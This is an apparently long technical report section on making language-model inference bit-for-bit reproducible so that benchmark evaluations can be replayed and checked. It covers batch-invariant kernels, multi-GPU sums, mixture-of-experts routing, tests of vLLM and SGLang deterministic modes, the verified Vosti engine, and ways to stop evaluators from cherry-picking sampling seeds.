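DeepSeek released V4, the model at the centre of the dispute over CAISI's results, on 24 April (DeepSeek, 2026). The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, describes batch-invariant kernels for the whole model. DeepSeek wanted training and inference to match bit for bit, partly to make errors easier to trace.

For attention during decoding, DeepSeek gave up split-KV and assigned each sequence to a single core. This leaves cores idle when the number of sequences is not a multiple of the number of cores. For example, a GPU with 100 cores and 110 sequences would process 100 sequences in a first wave and the other 10 in a second, leaving 90 cores idle during the second wave.

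DeepSeek therefore wrote two kernels. The first handles full waves, with one core per sequence. The second handles the last, partly filled wave and spreads each sequence over several cores, which exchange data through fast shared memory. DeepSeek designed the second kernel to add its numbers in the same order as the first, so a request gets the same bits from either. Batch-invariant kernels can divide the work differently as load changes, as long as they keep the order of addition the same.

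For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library, with its own library, DeepGEMM, and abandoned split-K in most cases. One multiplication in the model produces only 24 columns and still needs splitting when the batch is very small. In that case, one kernel stores each subtotal separately and a second adds them in a fixed order, which ensures run-to-run determinism. To be batch invariant, the multiplication must also give the same bits when the batch is too large to need splitting, and the report doesn't explain how it does so.

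These properties belong to DeepSeek's software and don't come with the published weights. CAISI's results for V4 Pro were batch invariant only if CAISI's serving software also had invariant kernels. Even then, they might not have matched DeepSeek's bit for bit. A kernel that adds in blocks of 256 and one that adds from start to finish can each be consistent and still produce different results. A replay therefore needs the same kernels as the original run, or kernels that add in the same order.

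### Keeping the batch the same size

Zhao and colleagues found a way to use mostly ordinary kernels. They observed that most fast kernels are position invariant, meaning that a request gets the same result anywhere in the batch as long as the batch keeps its shape. Their system, CoRun, therefore keeps the shape constant by processing each prompt on its own during prefill and filling the batch with dummy entries during decode. If the server's maximum is 32 requests and only 20 are active, CoRun adds 12 dummies.

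Two of the operations examined, attention with split-KV and a common method of adding numbers across GPUs, were not position invariant. CoRun turns off split-KV in decode and uses a fixed order for sums across GPUs. Its guarantee holds only if the hardware, software, number formats and division of the model among GPUs stay the same. A verifier would also need to use the same maximum batch size, which is one number for the whole run rather than a new one for every token.

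### Sums spread over several GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU, so servers often divide each layer's weights among several, a method called tensor parallelism. Batch-invariant kernels alone don't make the result independent of the number of GPUs, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains.

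A server can divide a matrix multiplication in two ways. If each GPU computes some of the columns of the result, every sum stays on one GPU and the division has no effect on the order. In other layers, each GPU holds only part of the summed dimension. The full product of the inputs X and the weights W is then

XW = X_1W_1 + X_2W_2 + … + X_CW_C,

where C is the number of GPUs. Each GPU computes one term, and the GPUs then add the terms together in a step called an all-reduce. Changing C changes where the sum breaks, much as changing the number of splits does within one GPU.

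Zhang and colleagues solve this with a fixed tree of additions. Suppose that the kernel has eight subtotals, s_1 to s_8. It always computes

((s_1 + s_2) + (s_3 + s_4)) + ((s_5 + s_6) + (s_7 + s_8)).

The order of the additions is the same whether one, two, four or eight GPUs do them. One GPU can do them all, two can each compute one half and then add the halves, four can each start with one pair of subtotals, and eight can each start with one subtotal.

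The researchers tested four dense models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with fixed sampling seeds. Qwen3-8B answered each AIME'24 problem under 12 configurations, which combined one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes. Ordinary kernels gave an average of 12 different texts per problem, so each configuration produced a different text. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.87, and adding the fixed tree reduced it to one, with no difference in the probabilities they compared.

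The figure of 7.87 is close to the maximum of eight texts expected from the kernels' design. One GPU has nothing to add across GPUs, and two GPUs have only two terms to add, whose order doesn't matter because a + b equals b + a. Each of those settings therefore gave one text for all three batch sizes. With four or eight GPUs, the order of the all-reduce could still vary with the batch, so each of those settings could give up to three texts.

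Such variation can occur in a ring all-reduce, a common method in which the GPUs pass partial sums around a circle. Different parts of the data start at different GPUs, so the order in which the partial sums for a value are added depends on its position in the data, which can shift with the batch size. The current vLLM mode uses a fixed order instead, which removes the effect of load for a given number of GPUs. However, vLLM doesn't guarantee the same bits if that number changes.

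A verifier with the same number of GPUs as the evaluator could omit the tree, provided that the all-reduce also follows a fixed order. The tree would be useful to a verifier with fewer GPUs. Zhang and colleagues leave compressed number formats to future work, which is a significant gap for evaluations like CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, which used FP8 weights.

Servers also divide work among GPUs in other ways. Some cause no problem, because putting whole layers on different GPUs does not break up any sum, and giving each GPU its own share of the requests changes only the batch size. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) extends the fixed tree to several other arrangements for reinforcement learning. Its software accepts only the numbers of GPUs for which its developers have proved that the order of addition stays the same. As of August 2026, it did not cover context parallelism, which divides the attention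 sum for a long text among GPUs.

### Mixture-of-experts routing

V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so its server must also choose which experts process each token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called the router scores every expert. The layer sends the token to the highest-scoring experts, for example eight out of 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and adds up their outputs, weighted according to their scores.

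A rounding error can change which expert the router chooses when two experts have nearly equal scores. The token then passes through different weights, so a difference in the last bits grows much larger. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that routers are sensitive even to small amounts of noise.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) estimates how much changes in routing matter when developers compress a model. It compares two runs of compressed versions of two mixture-of-experts models, one normal and one using the original model's router scores. The difference between the runs shows that routing accounted for 7 to 15% of the decisions that compression changed when the weights had 4 bits, and 48 to 66% when they had 8. Routing's share was therefore larger when the disturbance was smaller. This suggests that routing could also matter for the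 small rounding errors that server load causes, but the experiment did not vary the load.

Batch-invariant kernels prevent these changes. If every operation before the router produces the same bits, the router computes the same scores and, with a fixed rule for ties, chooses the same experts. Cankaya found no sign that routing adds randomness of its own. Several mixture-of-experts models, running on multiple GPUs with texts of about 120,000 tokens, gave identical log-probabilities in repeated vLLM runs.

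The experts' kernels also have to be batch-invariant. The number of tokens that reach an expert depends on the content of all the requests in the batch, so the shape of an expert's matrix multiplication can change even if the number of requests stays the same. A fast kernel might then add the numbers in a different order.

The server also has to add the experts' outputs in a consistent order. Jiang's software adds them in the order in which the router selected the experts, which doesn't depend on which GPUs the experts are on. Adding them in order of GPU number is a natural alternative, but that order changes when the server distributes the experts differently.

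Batch-invariant kernels don't help if the experts run on different kinds of processor. A verifier with few GPUs might keep some experts on the CPU, where intermediate results can round differently. *IsoMoE* (2026) notes that neither these kernels nor existing methods for matching results across hardware deal with the placement of experts in such mixed systems.

Batch-invariant kernels also can't correct for the limits on tokens per expert that Karvonen and colleagues mention. If other requests change which experts process a token, the calculation itself changes, and fixing the order of addition does not restore the original result.

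## Do current deterministic modes give identical outputs?

An original run and a replay can differ in more than server load. A server may also split a long prompt in different places, reuse cached values from an earlier request, or drop cached values when memory runs short and recompute them later. In September 2026, Qin and colleagues at Duke University tested whether the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang produce bit-identical results despite such changes. Most configurations did on one model, but on another, no configuration passed any of the four tests.

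### A definition for the whole server

The tests use the same paper's definition of determinism. Under a fixed configuration, W, two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state must get bitwise-identical logits at every output position that both runs reach. Other requests on the server and values left in its cache by earlier work must not affect the logits.

In symbols, each output is a record (ℓ, y), where ℓ is the full set of logits and y is the token that the sampler chose from them. Let V_1 be the first request's records in order, leaving out other requests' outputs and any steps in which this request produced nothing. Let V_2 be the same for the second request. Writing p for the prompts and s for the initial sampler states, the definition requires that, for every pair of runs under W,

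if p_1 = p_2 and s_1 = s_2, then V_1 ≼ V_2 or V_2 ≼ V_1,

where V_1 ≼ V_2 means that V_2 begins with V_1. The "or" allows for runs of different lengths. If one run breaks off after 300 tokens and the other continues to 500, the first 300 records have to agree. Even a server that never finishes an answer can meet the definition.

The definition allows a server to use batches, chunks or caches as long as the logits stay the same. In a replay, the evaluator's run on a busy server and the verifier's run on an idle one would have the same W. If the software met the definition, the verifier wouldn't need to know what else the evaluator's server had been processing.

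### Four tests

Qin and colleagues ran vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 on a single H200 GPU in BF16, using two small open models, Meta's Llama3.1-8B and Google's Gemma3-4B. They compared all the next-token logits. They tested each engine's deterministic mode with two attention backends (alternative sets of attention kernels), FlashAttention 3 (FA3) and Triton, which is named after the language its kernels are written in.

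The batch test ran 32 prompts alone and then in batches of two, four and eight, in various orders. The chunk test processed 18 prompts of up to 32,768 tokens, first whole and then in chunks of at most 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens.

In the prefill–decode test, the model generated an answer token by token. A separate copy of the engine then received the prompt and the first part of that answer as input and processed them in prefill. Because the preceding text was the same, the logits for the next token should have matched. The test covered 128 positions after each of three prompts.

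The prefix test compared running a request with an empty cache to running it after an earlier request had cached the same opening text. Some cases reused the whole text and others only part of it, and some reused text the model had generated.

The table gives the number of bitwise matches for the deterministic modes, with the number of comparisons at the top of each column.

| Model | Engine and backend | Batch (of 296) | Chunks (of 90) | Prefill–decode (of 384) | Prefix (of 14) |
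|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | vLLM, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | vLLM, Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | SGLang, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | SGLang, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| Gemma3-4B | SGLang, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma3-4B | SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

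With the deterministic modes off, both engines had mismatches in every test on both models. On Llama3.1-8B, for example, vLLM matched only 177 of the 296 batch pairs and 53 of the 384 prefill–decode pairs. Turning the deterministic mode on eliminated all of these mismatches. The mode helped much less on Gemma3-4B, where vLLM with FA3 did no better than in its default mode on the chunk and prefill–decode tests.

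These counts come from random token sequences whose lengths were chosen to fall near the points where a server changes how it works, so they don't measure failure rates for ordinary traffic. A single differing bit in the logits also counted as a mismatch, even if the model would still have picked the same token. But exact replay applies the same strict standard when it compares logits, and real benchmark prompts can have lengths near those points too.

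### Where the mismatches come from

In some of Gemma 3's layers, which use sliding-window attention, a token draws only on a limited number of the tokens just before it, and the kernel has to mask, or ignore, anything older. Whether FA3 uses this mask depends on an upper limit on text length for the whole batch. With a 1,024-token window, the kernel can skip the mask for a 500-token request if the other requests in the batch are also short, but a single 5,000-token request makes the mask necessary. This also affects which version of the kernel runs and how it divides the work into tiles, so the short request's additions can change even though the mask hides none of its tokens.

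SGLang has a related problem in decode, where the width of the table that records the locations of cached tokens can influence a similar choice even when the tokens are the same.

In vLLM's Triton backend, the trouble comes from tiles that hold nothing for a token to use. Attention turns scores into weights with exponentials, and to keep the numbers manageable, the kernel subtracts the highest score it has seen so far. The subtraction cancels out in exact arithmetic. With scores of −3 and −5, the first weight is

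e^0 / (e^0 + e^−2) = e^−3 / (e^−3 + e^−5) ≈ 0.88,

whether the kernel subtracts −3 or 0. In floating-point arithmetic the two versions may round differently. The running maximum starts at −∞, and a tile in which every score is masked should leave it there, but vLLM's kernel can replace it with 0. Which masked tiles the kernel visits depends on how the server has grouped the tokens, and so the rounding depends on that as well.

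SGLang's Triton backend failed on Llama3.1-8B, which has no sliding window, because it uses different algorithms for prefill and decode. LMSYS had used a fixed split size in the decode kernel, which made decode consistent with itself but can't make two different algorithms round the same way.

Qin and colleagues ran controlled tests that support these explanations, which account for only some of the mismatches. They also say that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, because an engine may not guarantee that kind of equality.

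### Why prefill against decode matters in a replay

A verifier who has the recorded answer can feed it to the model with the prompt and get the logits for every position in one prefill pass. This is much faster than generating the answer again, but it works as an exact check only if prefill and decode produce bitwise identical logits. With SGLang's Triton backend, a genuine record of a Llama3.1-8B run would fail this check at nearly every position.

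The verifier could avoid this by generating token by token, as the evaluator did. But the original run may have mixed the two phases. A server that runs short of memory can drop the cached values of a half-finished answer and later recompute them in prefill. Some servers also use speculative decoding, in which a faster method proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, much as it processes a prompt.

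Agents that use tools are more exposed to rounding differences between prefill and decode, because each new turn's prompt contains the model's earlier answers. If those answers are still in the cache, the server reuses the values from decode, and otherwise it recomputes them in prefill. If the engine rounds differently in the two phases, the agent's next step could depend on whether the earlier values were still cached. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, part of the documentation for the reinforcement-learning library verl, restricts the library's fully deterministic mode to single-turn tasks and advises using it only for debugging, regression tests or research.

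### What the developers tested and changed

SGLang's Triton backend had passed every test in LMSYS's launch announcement a year earlier. Those tests ran Qwen3-8B 50 times under different batching conditions and counted the distinct outputs. One prompt produced as many as 18 distinct outputs in normal mode, but every prompt produced only one in deterministic mode. LMSYS did not compare logits from prefill with logits from decode, so its result is consistent with the 3 matches out of 384.

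The SGLang (2026) package page lists four releases since the tested version, most recently 0.5.23 on 30 October, so some of the results may be out of date. But in early December SGLang's documentation still called the mode "fully deterministic" and listed the Triton backend as compatible with chunked prefill and prefix caching, with no warning about prefill and decode.

vLLM's documentation promises less. It describes outputs that don't depend on the batch size or the order of requests, and its list of validated models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. For one model with a sliding window, a version of IBM's Granite, vLLM says that it left out the test of decode against prefill because of how the window works in different layers. A user who read the list closely would have had reason to doubt the mode on Gemma 3. Someone who only turned the setting on would not.

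The release notes for vLLM's next version, *v0.29.0*, include a fix for logits that changed when the server reused a cached prefix. The fix applies to FlashInfer, a backend the Duke tests didn't cover, and the notes don't mention the Gemma 3 mismatches.

Work on reinforcement learning has produced closer matches for particular models. *Finish RL Training Faster* (vLLM, 2026), posted on 14 October, reports bitwise-identical log-probabilities in generation and in the training program's forward pass for two models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is from the same family as V4 Pro. The training program processes the whole text at once, as in prefill, so this is close to a prefill–decode test. A post on 6 November extends the work to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.1. These results came from aligning the kernels for each model, so they don't show that vLLM's general setting would produce identical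 log-probabilities for other models.

### How Vosti obtains its guarantee

Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, Vosti, to meet the definition. It can still batch requests, split prompts and reuse cached values, but it must not change the sequence of floating-point operations that produces each token's values. Its kernels and their tile sizes therefore stay fixed while the server runs.

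Vosti's cache follows similarly strict rules. A server looks for reusable pages of cached values by comparing hashes, or short fingerprints, of the text. Because two different texts can occasionally have the same hash, Vosti also checks the exact tokens, their position in the text and the page that came before. It never overwrites a shared page, and it makes new pages available for reuse only after the step that computed them has finished.

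The proof has two parts. The first concerns the engine, which the researchers wrote in Rust and checked with Verus, a tool that verifies proofs about Rust programs. Its central statement is that every cached value equals the one that a fresh computation would give. If a request's text so far is h, and h[1..p] is its first p tokens, then

cache(p) = f(W, h[1..p])

for every position p in the cache, where f is the result of starting from an empty cache. This holds trivially before the engine has stored anything. Verus checks that it stays true whenever the engine adds, shares or deletes a page.

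The next logits therefore depend only on W and h. Two requests with the same prompt start with the same h, so they get the same first logits. The sampler is a fixed function of the logits and its own state, so the requests also get the same first token. Their texts are then still equal, so the same argument applies to each later token.

This part of the proof treats each GPU operation as a black box and assumes it gives a request the same result in any batch. The second part justifies the assumption with a separate program that analyses the kernels' source code. For a matrix multiplication, the program compares one row in a batch of any size with the same row on its own. It pairs up the operations in the two cases and uses Z3, an automatic solver, to check that they match and have equal inputs. This covers every possible batch size, unlike a test.

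For attention, the analysis also has to relate prefill to decode. In prefill, the kernel may process extra tiles that only later tokens need. When a tile is fully masked for an earlier token, Vosti's kernel leaves that token's running totals exactly as they were, so it avoids the rounding problem in vLLM's Triton backend.

Vosti passed all four tests on seven Llama and Gemma models of up to 31 billion parameters. All 5,488 comparisons, 784 per model, matched bit for bit. On workloads dominated by decode, Vosti is comparable in speed to vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

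### What the proof takes on trust

The engine and the code that runs the model come to about 14,000 lines, with another 65,000 lines of proof. But the kernel analyser, at about 17,000 lines, has no proof. A mistake in how it translates kernels or constructs Z3 queries could let a faulty kernel through. Qin and colleagues also assume that the two parts of the proof match, since Verus accepts the kernels' guarantees without rechecking them.

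The analyser reads source code, so the guarantee also depends on the Triton compiler and the GPU carrying out that code as expected. The attention proof assumes that certain stored values are finite, which Vosti doesn't check while it runs. The 5,488 matches come from running compiled kernels on a real GPU, which would probably have exposed a gross error in these assumptions but can't rule out a rare one.

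The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a different compiler version, number format or type of hardware. Vosti runs on only one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, so it could not serve V4 Pro. Supporting such models would require routing that doesn't depend on the batch, and a proof that each token keeps its identity when the server regroups tokens by expert.

### Testing before a dispute

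Until an engine like Vosti covers the largest models, evaluators will have to rely on settings that may not work for their model. Suppose an evaluator tests Gemma3-4B on vLLM with batch invariance turned on and long prompts cut into chunks of 1,024 tokens. A verifier with memory to spare also turns on batch invariance but processes each prompt whole. In the Duke tests, none of the 90 comparisons of this kind matched. The verifier might therefore accuse an honest evaluator of tampering, and an evaluator who had tampered could cite the Duke results to explain the mismatch.

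Both parties therefore need to know before the evaluation how the exact combination of model, engine version and backend behaves. The backend is easy to overlook. If the user doesn't name one, SGLang's deterministic mode uses FA3 on H200 GPUs and FlashInfer or Triton on the newer B200s. CAISI used both kinds of GPU for V4 Pro. An engine update can also change the defaults, as vLLM 0.29.0 did for how it retains cached prefixes in models with sliding-window attention.

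Disabling some features leaves fewer things to test. vLLM's guide for Ascend chips starts the batch-invariant server with chunked prefill and prefix caching disabled. This removes two sources of variation but makes inference somewhat slower, and it wouldn't have helped with Gemma 3's batch mismatches.

Tests of deterministic modes also have to be demanding. In *Batch-invariance* (2025), Yang, In and Zhang tested vLLM's first batch-invariant code on small models and consumer GPUs, sending 1,000 identical requests at a time. None of the models was batch invariant. A compressed Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters gave 6 different answers to an arithmetic problem about a train and 632 to a programming task. The code was an early version, and they didn't test the model for which its developer had reported success, but the results still show that the choice of prompt matters a lot. They complain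 that developers often accept a mode as working after someone has tried one model on one machine.

The most relevant prompts for an evaluation are the benchmark's own. Before the real test, the parties could run a sample of them twice, once on an idle server and once under heavy load with different chunk sizes and a full cache, and check whether the logits match bit for bit. For agents, the sample would have to include several turns, so that the server sometimes reuses cached values for the model's earlier answers and sometimes recomputes them.

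## How is random sampling repeated, and who should choose the seed?

Identical logits produce identical text only if the sampler also makes the same random choices. An evaluator could avoid random sampling by testing at temperature 0, but that can be a different and harder test for the model.

### Why evaluations sample at random

Many models perform better with some randomness. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models on three mathematics benchmarks at temperatures from 0 to 1. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy, but scores also varied more between runs.

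The effect of temperature on scores depends on the model. In the ten-run tests on SWE-Bench Verified by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about 64% either way. Scores at temperature 0 were no steadier from run to run.

A developer whose model lost 11 points this way could fairly complain. Evaluators therefore usually adopt the developer's recommended settings, as CAISI did for V4 Pro. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, describes the same practice for most of the models it compares.

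Random sampling is still repeatable, because the seed fixes all the random numbers.

### Gumbel-Max sampling

The earlier three-token example used the inverse probability transform, which draws a single random number for each choice. Many servers, including vLLM, instead use Gumbel-Max sampling, which runs faster on GPUs. Karvonen and colleagues describe its steps.

The sampler first filters the candidate tokens. Top-k filtering keeps the k tokens with the highest logits, and top-p filtering keeps the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. All other tokens get a logit of −∞, so the sampler can't pick them.

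The sampler then draws a number u_i between 0 and 1 for each token i and converts it into "Gumbel noise",

g_i = −ln(−ln u_i).

Finally, it chooses the token with the largest value of ℓ_i + T × g_i, where ℓ_i is the token's logit and T is the temperature.

This gives each token the right chance of winning. Dividing all the totals by T and taking exponentials doesn't change which is largest, so the winner is also the token with the smallest value of

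(−ln u_i) / e^(ℓ_i/T).

Each of these values behaves like the waiting time for a random event with an average rate of e^(ℓ_i/T). The chance that a given event comes first is its rate divided by the total rate, which is the same formula that turns logits into probabilities.

The table uses the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 and three invented random numbers.

| Token | Logit | Random number u | Noise g | Logit + T × noise |
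|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.477 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| B | 1 | 0.764 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| C | 0 | 0.295 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

B wins by about 0.01, although A was almost three times as likely. Suppose the verifier uses the same seed, but rounding pushes A's logit up by one step. In FP16, the next representable number after 2 is about 2.002, so A's total is still just over 2.30 and B wins again. In BF16, the next number is about 2.016, which raises A's total to 2.32 and makes A the winner.

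Such near-ties are uncommon. When Karvonen and colleagues replayed outputs under a shared seed without batch-invariant kernels, over 98% of the tokens matched. Statistical checks that tolerate a few mismatches rely on this high match rate. An exact replay requires every token to match, so it requires both the seed and identical logits.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluation is All You Need* that fixing the seed does not by itself guarantee the same score. They ran DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models on vLLM, up to 16 times with each of 16 fixed seeds on three benchmarks. For the model with 14 billion parameters, the average score was still changing after eight repeats in 44 of the 48 combinations of seed and benchmark.

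### Keeping the random numbers in step

If a server drew all its random numbers from one generator, the numbers a request received would depend on how many other requests had already drawn. Server load would then affect the text even with batch-invariant kernels. vLLM avoids this by giving each seeded request its own generator. If the user doesn't set a seed, vLLM picks a new one at random, so an evaluator who wants a replay has to set the seeds and save them.

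A verifier's random number generator can also get out of sync with the original within a single request. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Ollama. When top-p filtering leaves only one token, Ollama picks it without drawing a random number. A verifier whose sampler always draws one would then be one number ahead, and would use the wrong random numbers for all later choices.

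The sampler can prevent this by computing each random number from the seed and the token's position, for example with a hash function. A skipped draw then has no effect on later ones. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses this method in a system that produces a cryptographic proof of a model's output. The system derives a separate number for each token of each answer from one seed for the whole batch.

The evaluator and the verifier also need the same type of generator, sampling algorithm and temperature. Different types of generator can turn the same seed into different numbers. In the example above, Gumbel-Max sampling chose B, but the inverse transform would have chosen A because the first random number, 0.477, is below A's share of 0.67. At a temperature of 0.6, Gumbel-Max would also have chosen A, since the same noise would give A a total of 2.18 and B only 1.79.

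Ties need a fixed rule, especially at temperature 0, where no noise separates two equal logits. Solberg breaks them by taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. His sampler also uses only whole numbers, which removes rounding differences from the sampling step but means it can never choose a token less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the top one.

Speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens for the main model to check, can also change the text that a seed produces. In one version, the main model keeps a proposed token only if it would have chosen the same one. With identical logits and noise, this gives the same text as ordinary decoding. Other versions accept a proposed token with a certain probability and draw a replacement if they reject it. This preserves each token's overall probability, but the same seed can produce different text than it would under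 ordinary decoding. Some versions also accept any draft token to which the main model assigns a high enough probability.

The verifier therefore needs to know which version of speculative decoding the evaluator used and, for some versions, also needs the draft model. Qin and colleagues point out that small differences in the logits can also change whether the main model accepts a proposal. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, but they expect each version to need its own checking procedure and perhaps extra records.

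### What model APIs promise

An evaluator that runs open weights on its own servers controls all these settings, but one that tests a closed model through a company's API can control only those the company offers.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage*, Chat Completions outputs vary by default. Users get "some control" through a seed they can set and a "system fingerprint", returned with the answer, that identifies the server configuration. In a separate guide to the seed, OpenAI promises only its best effort to make outputs repeatable. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, outputs will "mostly be identical". The fingerprint may change a few times a year as OpenAI updates its systems, and users cannot restore an old configuration for a replay.

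Microsoft describes the seed in its Azure service in nearly the same words, calls it a preview feature and warns that longer outputs are generally less repeatable. This seriously limits its use with reasoning models, whose outputs are long. OpenAI may also remove its seed parameter. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that the seed in Chat Completions is now marked as deprecated.

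Providers' current promises are not enough for an exact replay. Karvonen and colleagues say that providers would have to accept a seed for each request and disclose how they turn it into sampling noise. They recommend that providers of open models adopt one standard sampler, which would add little delay because sampling is rarely the bottleneck in inference. Until then, outsiders can check an open model's provider at temperature 0, but a dishonest provider could serve the correct model only for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

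### Picking the best seed

Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but an evaluator who chooses the seed can try 20, report the best score and discard the other 19 runs. Replay would not reveal this, because the reported run is genuine and reproduces exactly.

Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ across seeds. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one score is below μ + xσ. The chance that all n scores are below that level is Φ(x)^n, so the expected best score is

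μ + σ ∫ x d[Φ(x)^n].

For n = 20, the integral is about 1.87. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the best of 20 runs is expected to be about 1.9 points above the mean. This gain grows slowly with more runs, from about 1.5 points for 10 runs to 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. An evaluator comparing two models can report the best of 20 runs for one and the worst of 20 for the other, which moves the expected gap by about 3.7 points.

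Real spreads can be larger. Zhu and colleagues list repeated GPQA-Diamond runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The first 20 average 40.0% with a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, so the expected best score is nearly 6 points above the mean. The actual best was 47.0%. On the mathematics test AIME'25, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.0% with one seed, while the model twice its size scored 42.1% with another.

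Picking the best seed raises the score less on large benchmarks. The *Jais 3* report gives a standard deviation of 0.2 points or less for several of them, so the best of 20 seeds would add at most about 0.4 points. On the report's least stable benchmark, which has an average standard deviation of 3.1 points, it would add almost 6.

A verifier can't recognise a lucky seed by looking at it, because the only way to find one for a particular model and test is to run the test. Of the 16 seeds that Zhu and colleagues fixed, 23242 gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model its best GPQA-Diamond score, 46.0%, but it was unremarkable for the 7-billion-parameter model.

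An evaluator can change the score far more by choosing a separate seed for each question. In Bjarnason and colleagues' results, DeepSWE-preview, run with the agent program used in its training, solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. An evaluator who chose which of the five attempts to keep for each task could therefore report a score as low as about 16% or as high as about 53%. The record would not look suspicious, because it would only show seeds that differ from task to task.

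The parties can close this opening by agreeing on one seed for the whole evaluation run and a formula for deriving the others. For example, the seed for attempt r at question q could be

s_(q,r) = H(R, q, r),

where R is the run's seed and H is a hash function. A verifier can recompute every seed from R, so the evaluator has at most one number to choose. An agent's formula would also need the number of the turn.

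### Fixing the seed before the run

The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to announce the seed R before the official run. This stops it from choosing among official runs, but it could still have tried many seeds in private first, and nothing prevents that if the model is open and the evaluator already has the questions. Using a conventional seed such as R = 1 stops the evaluator from choosing the seed, but an evaluator who knows the seed early can still try different prompts or token limits in private and pick the most favorable combination.

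A better method is to fix everything else first and then choose the seed at random. The evaluator publishes a commitment to the weights, questions and settings. At an agreed later time, both parties take a public random value that neither could predict, such as a lottery result, and hash it together with the commitment to get the seed, R. The evaluator therefore can't try out the seed before committing to the settings or change them once the seed is known.

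*VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking inference on a network of computers that don't trust each other, follows a similar order. Each computer commits to its intermediate results, and a hash of all the commitments then decides which positions the others will audit. This needs no outside source of randomness such as a lottery, but the last computer to commit can see the other commitments, try several versions of its own, and post the one that selects the audit positions it prefers. Adding an outside random value that arrives after the deadline prevents this.

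The evaluator could still cheat when the randomness is public. It could prepare 20 commitments, get a seed for each and reveal only the best run, unless it has to register a single commitment with the other side. It could also claim that a disappointing run crashed and ask for a new seed. Rinberg and colleagues, who worry that a hacked server could hide stolen weights in its choice of outputs, require a limit on retries and a record that others can audit.

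Exact replay allows a stricter rule, which requires a crashed run to restart with the same seed. Since inference is deterministic, the restarted run should give the same outputs, so an honest evaluator loses nothing. The rule is weaker for agents, because their tools may respond differently the second time.

### Letting both parties contribute

Rivals may not agree on a source of public randomness. In Solberg's system, the customer sends the server a random number, and the seed is a hash of that number, the prompt, the sampling settings and a commitment to the weights. The server therefore can't choose the seed, but it could refuse to answer until a customer's number gives a favorable one. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals or send their numbers only once the server is obliged to answer.

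Applying this to an evaluation would move the choice of seed from the evaluator to the verifier. A verifier that already had the weights and the questions could run the test with many seeds and send the one that made the model look worst.

Both sides could contribute a number to the seed, but the order matters. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a proof system for commercial APIs in which the customer and the provider each supply one. Song acknowledges that the system doesn't stop a provider from trying many values of its own number. If the provider sees the customer's number first, it can work out the seed that each of its own candidates would produce, so the joint seed is no better than one the provider picked alone.

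Cryptographers usually solve this by having both parties commit to a number before either reveals one. Each party picks a long random number and sends the other a hash of it. Once both hashes have arrived, they reveal the numbers, check them against the hashes and combine them into R. Neither can adapt its number to the other's, so R is unpredictable as long as at least one party chose at random. A suspicious government that chooses its own number at random therefore doesn't need to trust its rival or any third party.

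The party that reveals second still has an advantage, because it learns R first and can refuse to continue. If it could run the test before revealing, and could reject one bad seed but had to accept the next, it would gain about 0.4 standard deviations on average. A deadline for revealing that is much shorter than the test would keep it from seeing the score first. The parties could also agree that whoever fails to reveal in time loses the right to contest the result.

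### Averaging over many seeds

Each seed matters less if the evaluator reports the mean of many runs. If the score of a single run has standard deviation σ, the mean of N independent runs has standard deviation σ/√N. With σ = 1 point and N = 10, that is about 0.32 points. An evaluator who picks the best of 20 such means gains about 0.6 points, compared with 1.9 for picking the best of 20 single runs, and has to make 200 runs instead of 20.

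This protection disappears if the evaluator picks the seeds one by one. It could report only the 10 best of the same 200 runs, and their mean would be about 2 points too high. The report would look more careful than a single run because it would show 10 seeds, an average and a small standard deviation. The parties therefore have to fix the number of runs in advance and derive all the seeds from R.

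Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least 10 runs for small mathematics tests. Zhu and colleagues calculate the number from the desired precision. To get within a margin ε of the model's true average, the evaluator needs

N ≥ (z × s / ε)²,

where s is the standard deviation between runs and z is 1.645 for 90% confidence. For a margin of 1 point, their 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 26 runs on GPQA-Diamond and 93 on AIME'24, which has fewer questions.

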